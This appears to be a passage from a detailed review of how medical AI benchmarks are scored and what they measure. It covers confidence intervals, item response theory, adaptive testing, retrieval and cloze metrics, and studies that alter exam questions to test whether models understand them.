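A model's score can be the same on every run and still be imprecise. GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 89.08% three times, but its confidence interval is 87.25% to 90.68% because a different set of questions would have given a different score. Wang distinguishes *prediction noise*, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeat runs on the same questions reduces only prediction noise.

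Repeat runs are still worthwhile for models whose answers vary from run to run. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to detect the difference. Pairing the models' results question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeat runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

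### The ceiling

The standard error shrinks as a model's accuracy, p, approaches 1, because it depends on p(1 − p). On MedQA, the margin of error falls from 1.6 points at 90% accuracy to 0.9 points at 97%. The differences between models shrink even faster, so the standard error can't be used to tell whether a test is saturated, meaning that scores have reached its ceiling.

Suppose two models can answer every easy question, but one can answer 60% of hard questions and the other 80%. On a test with 980 easy questions and 20 hard ones, their expected scores would be 99.2% and 99.6%. Each score would have a standard error of less than 0.3 points, but the expected gap would be only four questions, so chance could easily reverse the models' order. On a test of 1,000 hard questions, the standard errors would rise above 1.2 points, but the expected gap would be 200 questions, far too large for chance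 to reverse.

MedQA increasingly resembles the first of these tests. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that all twelve models in their main comparison correctly answered the same 668 questions (52%), including Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that scored only 67.48% overall. All twelve missed another 12 questions. Only the remaining 593 questions separated any of the models, and far fewer separate the best. The confidence intervals of the four leading models overlapped on all four benchmarks, and they conclude that a table of such scores can be used to sort models into tiers but not to rank those at the top.

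Errors in the answer key make high scores even less informative. GPT-6.1 Sol missed only 40 questions. If about 94 questions are faulty, as the physicians' review in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* suggests, its answers matched the key on at least 54 of them.

A score can also stop rising well below 100%. The best result on PubMedQA in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison was 81.6%, hardly above the 81.2% that GPT-4 reached in 2023. All twelve models missed the same 8.4% of its questions, so disputed labels probably explain part of the plateau. MedBullets leaves more room for improvement, since only 33% of its questions were solved by all twelve models, but its small size makes each score less precise.

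### Item response theory

Accuracy gives every question the same weight, so 20 correct answers to easy questions count as much as 20 to hard ones. *Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on a common scale. Exam boards have used it for decades. The version most common in this research, the two-parameter logistic model, gives the probability of a correct answer as

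P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which determines how steeply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. Items with higher discrimination separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If a is 1 and b is 0, test-takers with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have a 50%, 73% and 88% chance of answering correctly.

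The *item information*, a²P(1 − P), measures how much an answer helps to estimate θ. It is greatest when the outcome is most uncertain. For a model with an ability of 2, an item with a = 1 and a difficulty of 2 provides 0.25 units of information. An item with the same a and a difficulty of −2 provides only 0.018, because the model will almost certainly get it right. It would take about 14 of these easy items to match the hard one, which is why questions that every model answers correctly do little to help rank the best models. The standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

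Researchers estimate a and b from many earlier answers, a step known as calibration. Luo and colleagues used the answers of their 71 language models to 1,100 questions, 100 for each of 11 medical topics. They first checked whether the questions on each topic seemed to measure a single ability, and kept only 645. Communication skills kept the fewest questions, 31 of 100, so a single accuracy score for that topic would have mixed several different things. For models left out of the calibration, their method used the remaining questions and correctly predicted 83.3% of answers to questions those models had not yet answered. The resulting rankings agreed with outside benchmarks slightly better than accuracy rankings did, by a few hundredths on a scale with a maximum of 1.

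The two-parameter model has no guessing floor, so it predicts that a very weak language model will get almost nothing right, even on four-option questions. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success for each item. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that this floor stayed fairly consistent when the same questions appeared in different languages. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), the extra parameter improved the fit on only one of eight benchmarks, but those benchmarks test whether responses are safe, so the result may not apply to medical exams.

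A single ability number also doesn't show when a model is unexpectedly good or bad at particular questions. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places models and questions on a map to capture these cases. The closer a model is to a question, the better its chance of answering correctly.

### Adaptive testing

Once the items have known difficulties, a test no longer needs to give every model every question. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used this procedure:

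1. The program picks the first item at random.
2. The model answers with a letter, and the program marks it.
3. The program updates its estimate of θ from all the answers so far, starting from the assumption that abilities follow a normal distribution around 0. A correct answer to a first item of average difficulty and discrimination raises the estimate from 0 to about 0.4.
4. It calculates how much information each unused item would provide at the new estimate, and gives the model the item that would provide the most.
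5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the standard error of θ is 0.316 or lower, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.90.

The team chose this stopping rule after simulating 3,600 test-takers. Adaptive selection needed 58 items on average to meet it, about a third fewer than the 89 needed with random selection. The rest of the reduction from the full test comes from accepting a less precise estimate.

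The questions came from a Chinese national examination centre's secure bank of 2,815 multiple-choice items. More than 40,000 fourth- and fifth-year medical students had already answered items from the bank, and their answers provided the calibration. Because the bank is not public, models are much less likely to have trained on it. Each of 38 language models answered every item in the bank and then took an adaptive test. The adaptive tests used 37 items on average, or 1.3% of the bank, and their ability estimates correlated with the full-bank estimates at r = 0.988. The average time per model fell from almost seven hours to about eight minutes.

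Zheng and colleagues report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full question bank. But the full-bank estimates for the top two, OpenAI's o1 and a model listed as gemini-pro, were 2.25 and 2.24, and the adaptive estimates had a standard error of about 0.3. With errors that large, at least a few neighbouring models should have swapped places. The two sets of estimates also typically differed by only 0.15, about half the difference expected from that standard error. The reduction in questions is credible because it follows from the stopping rule, but the perfect match in rankings needs replication.

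The question bank is also too easy for the best models. Its items range in difficulty from −1.11 to 1.44, with most close to 0, while the best models have abilities above 2. The program therefore had no well-matched questions for these models, and it needed 73 items for o1 but only 23 for some models of moderate ability. Adaptive testing makes better use of the hard questions in a bank, but it doesn't remove the need to write them.

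Zheng and colleagues chose multiple-choice items partly because calibration requires many consistently marked answers, which a national exam had already produced. With free-text answers, differences between graders would add noise to the estimates of difficulty and discrimination that the program uses to choose each question. They also note that medical licensing exams around the world use multiple-choice questions, and cite evidence that good ones can test clinical reasoning as well as recall. They accept that the method could work with any scored item, including short written answers, if a large enough calibrated bank existed.

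### What the ability estimate means

On the students' scale, o1's ability of 2.25 is more than two standard deviations above the average, but this does not mean that o1 has the abilities of an outstanding medical student. The scale relies on the fact that students who could answer hard questions could usually answer easy ones too, which may not be true of language models. Luo and colleagues found some models whose success depended little on a question's difficulty, and Zheng and colleagues warn that a model can solve complex cases and still lack basic knowledge that matters for safety. Zheng and colleagues treat θ only as an index of performance on this question bank under fixed conditions, not as a measure of clinical ability, although it did correlate with scores on a set of free-text questions.

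Adaptive selection makes such gaps harder to find because it gives a strong model few easy questions. A model might show that it can recognize rare metabolic disorders but never be asked whether crushing chest pain requires an ambulance. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a required set of basic safety questions and stopping the test if the model fails them.

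## How retrieval and fill-in-the-blank tests work

In a retrieval test, a system has to find relevant documents among thousands or millions of others. In a fill-in-the-blank test, a model has to supply a missing term. Neither test presents the correct answer in a short list of options, as a multiple-choice question does. Both have an answer key, but it is rarely complete. It may omit a useful document that nobody read or a correct term that nobody listed.

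### Scoring a ranked list

A retrieval benchmark consists of queries, a collection of documents, and relevance labels, which record people's judgements of how well a document answers a query. The system returns a ranked list of documents for each query.

Suppose a collection has four useful pages for the query "chest pain left arm when to call ambulance". Two answer it fully and have a label of 2. The other two answer part of it and have a label of 1. A search engine returns these five pages:

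| Rank | Page | Label | Label ÷ log₂(rank + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common causes of chest pain | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Diet and heartburn | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Heart attack: when to call an ambulance | 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Exercises for a stiff shoulder | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Ambulance service advice on heart attacks | 2 | 0.77 |

*Precision* is the share of returned documents that are relevant, here three out of five (60%). *Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the system returned, here three out of four (75%). Neither measure depends on the order of the results.

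*nDCG*, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, does depend on the order. It divides each label by log₂(rank + 1), so pages further down count for less, and adds up the results. The total here is 2.77. Listing all four useful pages first, with the best at the top, would give 4.19, the highest possible total, so the nDCG is 2.77/4.19, or 0.66. If the engine had put the two heart attack pages first and the page on common causes third, the nDCG would have been 0.90. Researchers often report nDCG@10, which counts only the first ten results.

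### BioASQ and TREC

BioASQ is an annual competition in which biomedical experts write questions and record the documents, passages and answers they accept. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 round had 280 new questions. Systems first searched PubMed for documents and passages. They then answered the questions, first without help and then with material the experts had selected.

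BioASQ scores the document search by mean average precision. The score for each question is the sum of the precision at every rank where a relevant document appears, divided by the number of relevant documents. The chest pain list would score (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/4, or 0.57. The best BioASQ systems scored between 0.21 and 0.28, depending on the batch of questions.

For passages, BioASQ uses F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). The best systems averaged 0.095 in 2026, down from 0.244 in 2025. Nentidis and colleagues suggest the drop may be linked to new experts, who wrote 64% of the questions in a style not found in the training data. The 2026 scores are preliminary and may rise, because experts still have to review the systems' results and add relevant material missing from the answer key. But the 2025 scores were also preliminary, so an unfinished key does not easily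 explain the drop.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organizes, has held medical search competitions since 2003. In *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic*, Roberts, Alam and colleagues (2021) describe TREC-COVID, which tested searches of the coronavirus literature in 2020, and list earlier competitions for genomics researchers, clinicians looking for evidence on diagnosis and treatment, and cancer specialists.

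The most recent of these competitions, BioGen, tests written answers with citations. Most of its questions come from lay people who wrote to the US National Library of Medicine. *Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round. Assessors labelled each statement in an answer as required, borderline, unnecessary or inappropriate. For example, advice to see a doctor could count as unnecessary if the person had already contacted one. Assessors then labelled each cited abstract as supporting the statement, contradicting it, neutral or irrelevant.

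The 2025 round added a task in which systems receive a sentence from an answer and look for abstracts that support or contradict it. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a participant's paper, describes this as a shift from testing whether systems can cite sources to testing whether they can also challenge an answer.

### Documents that nobody judged

By its last round, TREC-COVID had 50 questions and 191,175 articles, too many for people to judge every article for every question. The organizers therefore used *pooling*, in which assessors judge only the articles that the competing systems rank near the top. In the first round, the pool for each question was the top seven results from one submission per team. The final set of 69,318 judgements covers about 0.7% of the possible question-article pairs. Most scoring methods treat unjudged articles as irrelevant, so a system gets no credit for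 finding a good one.

*BEIR* (2021), a collection of search benchmarks, includes an experiment on how unjudged documents affect scores. On TREC-COVID, BM25, which matches keywords, had an nDCG@10 of 0.656, and ANCE, which uses a neural network to compare meanings, had 0.654. But assessors had never seen 14.4% of ANCE's top-ten results, against 6.4% of BM25's. After the BEIR team judged the 980 missing question-document pairs, without knowing which system had found each one, BM25's score rose to 0.668 and ANCE's to 0.735. The original scores had hidden ANCE's clear lead because the systems that supplied documents for the first round of judging had mostly found the kind that keyword matching finds.

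Some measures are less affected by missing labels. *CO-Search* (2020), which describes a search engine for coronavirus research, mentions one called bpref. It considers only judged documents and checks whether the relevant ones rank above the irrelevant ones. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) reports that BioGen used "soft recall" for its new task in 2025. A system gets full marks for a sentence if at least one of the sentence's citations is among the abstracts that assessors accepted. This is fairer to systems with unjudged citations, but a system that finds one of ten good abstracts scores the same as one that finds all ten.

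The existing labels also depend on individual judgement. TREC-COVID's assessors were literature indexers, medical students and people with medical or biomedical degrees, and no second person checked their labels, which Roberts and colleagues note is standard practice in search research. They advise researchers to count the unjudged documents in each system's results and, when the counts are uneven, to require a larger difference in scores before concluding that one system is better.

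### Finding facts in patient records

An earlier TREC competition tested whether systems could find the records of patients who might suit a research study, such as a clinical trial. Newer tests require models to find facts or take actions within a record system. McKinney and colleagues give MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench as examples. In these tests, a model works as an agent, planning and carrying out a series of steps, and may have to request patient data through FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records.

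When a clinician asks for a patient's latest potassium level, the record may contain thirty potassium results, including an old one that someone copied into yesterday's note. A model that would interpret the right result correctly can still fail by requesting the wrong date range. McKinney and colleagues therefore want these benchmarks to assess both how well the agent navigates the system and what it writes.

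Knowledge of the research literature may not transfer well to clinical records. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of text from clinical practice, found that most medical models did worse than general-purpose ones. It says this is partly because developers had built the medical models on outdated base models and trained them mainly on research literature.

### Filling in a blank

Researchers also call a fill-in-the-blank test a *cloze* test. *CliCR* (Šuster and Daelemans, 2018) presents a large medical cloze test built from almost 12,000 case reports in a British journal. Each report ends with a few "learning points", and a program made each question by deleting one medical term from a learning point. One question is "Patients with ADHD have higher incidence of ____", and the answer is "enuresis". The model reads the rest of the report and fills in the blank. The team removed questions whose wording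 also appeared in the report, since a simple text search could answer them, and kept about 100,000.

The two main scores were *exact match* and *token F1*. Exact match gives a mark only if the answer is identical to an accepted one, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles such as "the". Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that are in the accepted answer, with recall, the share of the accepted answer's words that the model gave.

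| Accepted answer | Model's answer | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| chest CT | interval CT scans of the chest | 0 | 0.57 |
| renal failure | kidney breakdown | 0 | 0 |
| type 1 diabetes | type 2 diabetes | 0 | 0.67 |

The CT and kidney examples come from Šuster and Daelemans. The diabetes example shows the opposite problem, in which a wrong diagnosis scores higher than a reasonable paraphrase. The choice of measure can also change how two versions of the same program compare. Two versions of the best program in the study had almost equal F1 scores (33.2% and 33.9%), but the first got 24.5% of answers exactly right and the second got 14.9%. The second version tended to write longer answers.

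To allow for synonyms, the team added alternatives from a medical vocabulary, about four per answer. Even with these, a reader with medical training scored only 35% on exact match and 53.7% on F1 in a sample of 100 questions. About 16 of those questions could not be answered from the report, and many others had more than one good answer, so the low score reflects the test's flaws at least as much as the reader's ability.

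Other measures convert both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compare the lists. They give more credit for paraphrases, but McKinney and colleagues warn that they can miss negations and differences in numbers, and a missed "no" or a wrong dose can be dangerous.

Supplying options is another way around the problem. BIOMRC, a fill-in-the-blank test built from research abstracts, comes with a list of candidate terms, and Subramanian and colleagues treated it as multiple choice. They distrusted measures of text overlap, and their results support that distrust. Flan-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, had the best accuracy on their multiple-choice questions, 56.5%. But on free-text questions it scored 11.5 on ROUGE-L, an overlap measure, while Falcon-Instruct scored 17.2 despite doing little better than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions.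 The two sets of questions differ, but Falcon-Instruct's higher ROUGE-L score seems unlikely to reflect greater medical knowledge.

### Cloze scoring

"Cloze scoring" is a way to score multiple-choice questions and, despite its name, doesn't involve deleting a word or having the model write one. The researcher gives the model a question without its options, then calculates the probability the model assigns to the full text of each option as a continuation. The most probable option counts as the model's answer. When scoring by letter, the researcher gives the model all the options along with the question.

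The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers are at a disadvantage. If a model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.1, and each token of a four-token answer a probability of 0.5, the longer answer gets a total of about 0.06. Researchers often correct for this by averaging over the tokens, which would favour the longer answer here. Synonyms can also distort the scores, because a model that gives "heart attack" a high probability may give "myocardial infarction" a low one.

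Cloze scoring suits base models, which can continue a text but haven't been trained to follow instructions. Chat models can answer the question directly, and the companies that sell them often don't reveal token probabilities, so researchers now mostly score what the model writes. In Subramanian and colleagues' comparison, instruction training on non-medical tasks raised the multiple-choice accuracy of three out of four models by three to four percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the models following the answer format better.

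Fill-in-the-blank (cloze) tests are no longer prominent in medicine. McKinney and colleagues' review from October 2026 sorts benchmarks into multiple-choice, agentic, conversational and reasoning tests, and has no group for cloze tests. The closest equivalent still in regular use is BioASQ's "factoid" question, which asks for a single name, such as a gene or disease. BioASQ's experts read the systems' answers and add valid synonyms to the answer key, which is slower than taking synonyms from a vocabulary but should find more.

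### Do good sources lead to good answers?

BioASQ offers a useful comparison, because systems answer the same questions with and without the experts' material. These are the best scores in 2026, averaged over the four batches:

| Type of question | Measure | Without experts' material | With experts' material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Macro-F1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Single name | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.45 | 0.52 |
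| List of names | F1 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". The reciprocal rank is 1 if the first name a system suggests is correct, ½ if the second is, and so on. Good sources helped most with lists, where a system has to find every item, and hardly at all with yes-or-no questions, where there was little room to improve. The comparison is rough because different systems may have scored highest in each case and a batch had as few as 11 yes-or-no questions. Even with the experts' material, the best lists were only about half right.

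BioGen's first round suggests that an answer can be good without good citations. One submission covered 40.3% of the required points, meaning those made by statements that assessors marked as required in any submission. It scored zero when only statements with supporting evidence counted. Nine of the 30 submissions answered each of the 65 questions at least partially, but no submission covered half of the required points.

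*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above search results, usually with citations. In September 2026 the team entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and obtained 3,474 usable overviews. GPT-4.1 then graded them against the physicians' rubrics.

The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They scored 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness, and 89% of the accuracy points they lost were for missing content. Completeness was low partly because physicians wrote the criteria for somewhat longer chatbot answers. The overviews referred people to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of emergencies. But where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made such a claim.

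A second program checked 12,175 statements against the pages they cited and found support for 47.1%. The program was stricter than human readers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% interval 45.3% to 68.6%). One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

Overviews whose citations supported their statements did not have higher combined scores for medical accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The 320 overviews without citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%. The quality of the cited websites, judged by signs such as a named author with credentials, was also almost unrelated to the score.

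Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer mostly from what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. The web pages may also be out of date. Separating these explanations would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without search.

The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The program that checked the citations disagreed with human readers on 19 of 100 statements, and about half of all statements could not be checked or did not need checking. These errors push a correlation towards zero. Uncited overviews were more common for long and high-risk questions, so comparing them with cited ones is uneven. A statement can also match a source that is wrong. The study gives good reason not to treat a citation as a sign of accuracy, but BioASQ's results suggest better sources can still help when a question depends on details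 the model doesn't know.

### What these tests isolate

When a model gets a multiple-choice question wrong, the score doesn't show whether it lacked a fact or misused one. BioASQ can separate these failures, because a system that still answers badly when given the experts' material has a problem other than search. BioGen's labels show whether evidence supports each sentence of an answer, which multiple-choice scores don't measure. A model is unlikely to guess the right answer on a cloze test that gives no options.

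A search test usually starts after someone has worked out what to look for. For example, a person asking whether their father can take an antacid would have to suspect a heart attack before searching for advice about chest pain and ambulances. BioGen comes closer to real use because it starts from lay people's questions. One question from 2025 is whether sepsis requires a hospital stay if the only symptom is extreme thirst. According to the accompanying description, a clinician has already recommended hospital, and the patient has urgent deadlines. An answer could cite good evidence for every sentence and still not persuade the patient to go.

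## Whether a correct choice shows medical understanding

A model can choose the right answer by working through the case, by recognizing the answer in the list, or by recalling the question from its training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that all three receive the same score. To distinguish them, researchers alter a question and compare a model's results before and after. Each alteration relies on a prediction about how a model that understands the medicine would respond. The table applies the main alterations to the earlier question about a man with crushing chest pain.

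| Alteration | What the model sees | What a model that knows the medicine should do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the question | Only the options: antacid, clinic visit, ambulance, ibuprofen | Score no better than guessing |
| Shuffle the options | "Call an ambulance" moves from C to A | Choose A |
| Remove the right answer | "None of the other answers" replaces "Call an ambulance" | Choose "None of the other answers" |
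| Remove the options | The case, then "What should he do?" | Say that he should call an ambulance |
| Invent the medicine | A similar question about an organ that does not exist | Score no better than guessing |

Some of these predictions are more reliable than others. Someone who saw only the four options might well pick the ambulance, assuming that ibuprofen and rest would not be the correct answer to an exam question.

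### Removing the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (*Artifacts or Abduction*, 2024) gave language models only the answer options from general benchmarks, without the questions. The models beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by as much as 33 percentage points, according to Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, 2026). Memorization did not fully explain this. The models seem to have compared the options with one another, and sometimes to have inferred the question.

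In *The Pitfalls of Multiple-Choice Questions in Generative AI and Medical Education*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) blanked out the whole question in medical exam items and left only the answer options. GPT-4o still chose the right option about 37% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. That advantage is real but modest, so a model that scores 90% on complete questions must get most of its marks from reading them.

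Option length is a cue that needs no medical knowledge. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) covers 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6%. A program that also used ten other surface features, such as negations and words like "always", did no better. The language models showed no clear sign of relying on these cues. They scored 93.2% on the questions that the program got right and 91.7% on the others. This small difference disappeared after adjusting for how hard the questions were for human candidates, so a cue can be present without much effect on a strong model's score.

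Other experiments remove only part of the question. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, stress-tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on medical benchmarks that combine text and images. The models often answered correctly without the images, and changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt. The Spanish study ran a version of this test by accident, because its software did not send the images for the nursing and pharmacy exams. Models still answered 71.2% of those image questions correctly, compared with 95.1% of the other questions. The written case often gives enough information, so a right answer without the image isn't necessarily a guess, but it does mean that the question is a poor test of reading images.

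### Shuffling and rewording

In *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that MedBench, the Chinese benchmark, presents each multiple-choice question five times, with the right answer in a different position from A to E each time. Each version counts separately towards accuracy, so a model that answers four of the five correctly earns 80% for that question. In a separate robustness check, the program shuffles the options of multiple-answer questions ten times and gives credit only if the model answers every version correctly.

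The scoring rule affects what a score means. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly wherever the right option appears, and picks A on the rest. Averaged over the five versions of each question, it would score 84%, because A is right in one version of each question it can't answer. If all five versions had to be right, it would score 80%. Averaging stops a model from benefiting when the right answers happen to fall on the letter it tends to pick, but still gives credit for guessing.

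Jiang and colleagues report results for ten models, including GPT-4, from the second half of 2024. On questions about safety and ethics, accuracy was 0.80 and robustness 0.79. On medical knowledge, they were 0.86 and 0.94. The paper defines robustness in one place as giving consistent answers and in another as giving correct ones, so a robustness score higher than the accuracy is hard to interpret.

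Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, tested eight models, up to OpenAI's o1, on questions that the models had already answered correctly. When the answer options were shuffled, most large models kept choosing the same answer, but small models often switched. Wen and colleagues conclude that the small models had memorized answers without applying any knowledge. That may be too strong, because a weak model gets some questions right by luck or because it favours a certain letter, and it will also lose those successes when the options move.

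The wording of the instructions can matter more than the order of the options. Lasik and colleagues found that models favoured whichever letter an earlier team had used as a sample answer in its prompt. When they simplified the instructions and, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers, the average score of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. Blind guessing would have earned 20% on these five-option questions, so the original score was almost useless as a measure of the model's medical knowledge, which the format had hidden rather than exaggerated.

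A harder version of the test uses several kinds of question to check the same fact. In *MultifacetEval*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues turned 800 MedQA questions into true-or-false statements, questions with several right answers, and questions where the model checks a proposed answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 picked the correct symptom from a list and then judged a statement of the same fact to be false. The 13 models were much better at comparing options than at the other tasks. Zhou and colleagues set a severe standard, counting a fact as mastered only if the model answers every question about it correctly. A model with a 90% chance of answering each of four independent questions correctly would master only 66% of facts. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

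### When none of the options is right

A model that has worked out that the man needs an ambulance should notice when the answer choices don't include one. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 MedQA questions. A clinician confirmed that this was the correct choice in 68 of them, and six models answered both versions of those 68.

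All six models did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. These were the only two of the six trained to reason at length. Llama 3.3 70B fell furthest, from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o fell by between 26 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table match these drops to the models differently. The confidence intervals are also doubtful, because every limit is a multiple of 1/74, as if they had been calculated from 74 questions instead of 68.

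Bedi and colleagues argue that a fall in the score suggests pattern matching, because the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions. The reasoning isn't quite the same for some questions, since many exam questions ask for the *most likely* diagnosis or the *best* next step. With Guillain-Barré syndrome removed from the list, poliomyelitis may become the most likely diagnosis that remains, and a careful reader could defend choosing it. This probably explains some of the 32 questions that failed the clinician's check. The alteration also adds a "none of the above" option, which the NBME guide advises examiners against using. No physicians took the altered test, so we don't know how far their scores would have fallen.

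Still, every study that looked for this weakness has found it. All eight models that Wen and colleagues tested became substantially inconsistent when no listed option was correct. When the instructions allowed "None of the above" but the list didn't include it, most models recognized that no listed option was correct less than 40% of the time. A model that always prefers a listed option could be dangerous in a clinic if someone gives it a list of diagnoses that omits the right one.

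### The altered Polish exams

Lasik and colleagues carried out the largest of these experiments. They collected 38,431 questions from exams for Polish doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, and altered 68% of them. Each question has five options. Apart from turning some questions into open-ended ones, the team made three changes:

- **Statements.** Some questions list numbered statements and offer combinations of them as options, such as "1, 3 and 4". The model now had to list the true statements itself.
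- **Several answers.** The team deleted options such as "C and D are correct" and asked for every correct answer.
- **None correct.** "None of the answers is correct" replaced the right option.

The table shows the share of correct answers before and after each change on the Polish-language final exam for medical graduates.

| Model | Statements | Several answers | None correct |
|---|---|---|---|
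| Qwen3.5-122B | 84.0% → 62.8% | 82.5% → 55.3% | 88.3% → 52.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% → 50.5% | 71.5% → 56.5% | 78.4% → 12.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.7% → 2.6% | 50.4% → 18.3% | 66.7% → 9.6% |
| MediPhi | 31.8% → 10.0% | 47.2% → 18.3% | 33.5% → 61.0% |

Qwen3.5-122B was the best of the 21 models, but its average score across all the exams and the three changes fell from 77.3% to 47.0%. Part of the drop occurs because random guesses are less likely to be right. They succeed 20% of the time on the original questions, but only about 3% of the time when there are 31 possible combinations of five statements. The model also has to judge every statement correctly, whereas the original options often let it find the answer by checking only one or two.

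The smaller Gemma model probably scored 2.6% because it mishandled the Polish instructions or the required format, not because it lacked medical knowledge. It scored 41.3% on the statement questions in the English version of the exam, and the larger Gemma model scored 43.4% on the Polish ones.

Another problem is that "None of the answers is correct" is the right answer to every altered question of this type, so a program that always chose it would score 100%. MediPhi nearly doubled its score in Polish because it tended to choose that option. It didn't do so in English, and its score fell from 63.5% to 20.1%. A fairer test would mix in questions where "None" is wrong, and the same criticism applies to Bedi and colleagues' 68 questions. Llama 3.3's score of 12.6% is still poor, though, because random guessing would score higher.

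### Removing the options

In the most recent test, in September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, with and without the answer options. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge the free-text answers against the key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them, and every model lost between about 24 and 40 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, scored highest without the options.

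Smaller models lost more accuracy without the answer options. The larger model from each company led the smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without them, so multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. MedGemma 4B and 27B, Google's medical models, had the two largest drops. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training may make a model depend more on the options. The evidence for this is weak, because the two models belong to one family and the 4B model's drop on MedBullets was about average.

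The fall of 31 points probably overstates how much the options help, because many questions stop making sense without them. One MedMCQA question in the set reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and nobody could guess which true statement the examiner had in mind. Arias-Duart and colleagues discarded about a quarter of their rewritten Spanish questions for this reason. Six medical experts who reviewed Lasik and colleagues' open-ended questions rejected 167 of 1,200 samples as invalid. Nananukul and Kejriwal don't describe filtering out such questions.

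The models may also have reasoned less without the options. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question in the multiple-choice test, counting both the prompt and the reply, but only about 530 in the open test. Other models used about 1,600 tokens per question in the multiple-choice test, so a long prompt can't account for the difference. Reasoning less could have affected the open-test scores, since Kimi K2.5 scored almost ten points lower on ordinary MedQA questions with reasoning switched off.

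Earlier studies found falls of very different sizes:

| Study | Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK exam, single-step questions | ChatGPT 4.0 | 90% | 73.1% |
| UK exam, multistep questions | ChatGPT 4.0 | 83.6% | 57.4% |
| German obstetrics and gynaecology cases | ChatGPT | 84.8% | 80.5% |

The UK results come from *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0’s Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)*, which separates wrong answers from indeterminate ones. On questions about managing a patient's condition, ChatGPT's answers without options were 51.2% correct, 32.6% indeterminate and 16.2% wrong. Many of the lost marks came from answers that did not commit to the expected choice. *ChatGPT’s performance in German OB/GYN exams* found no statistically significant fall in accuracy when the options were removed. It left out questions that can't be answered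 without options, such as "which answer is incorrect?" With just 41 questions, it could easily have missed a fall of ten points.

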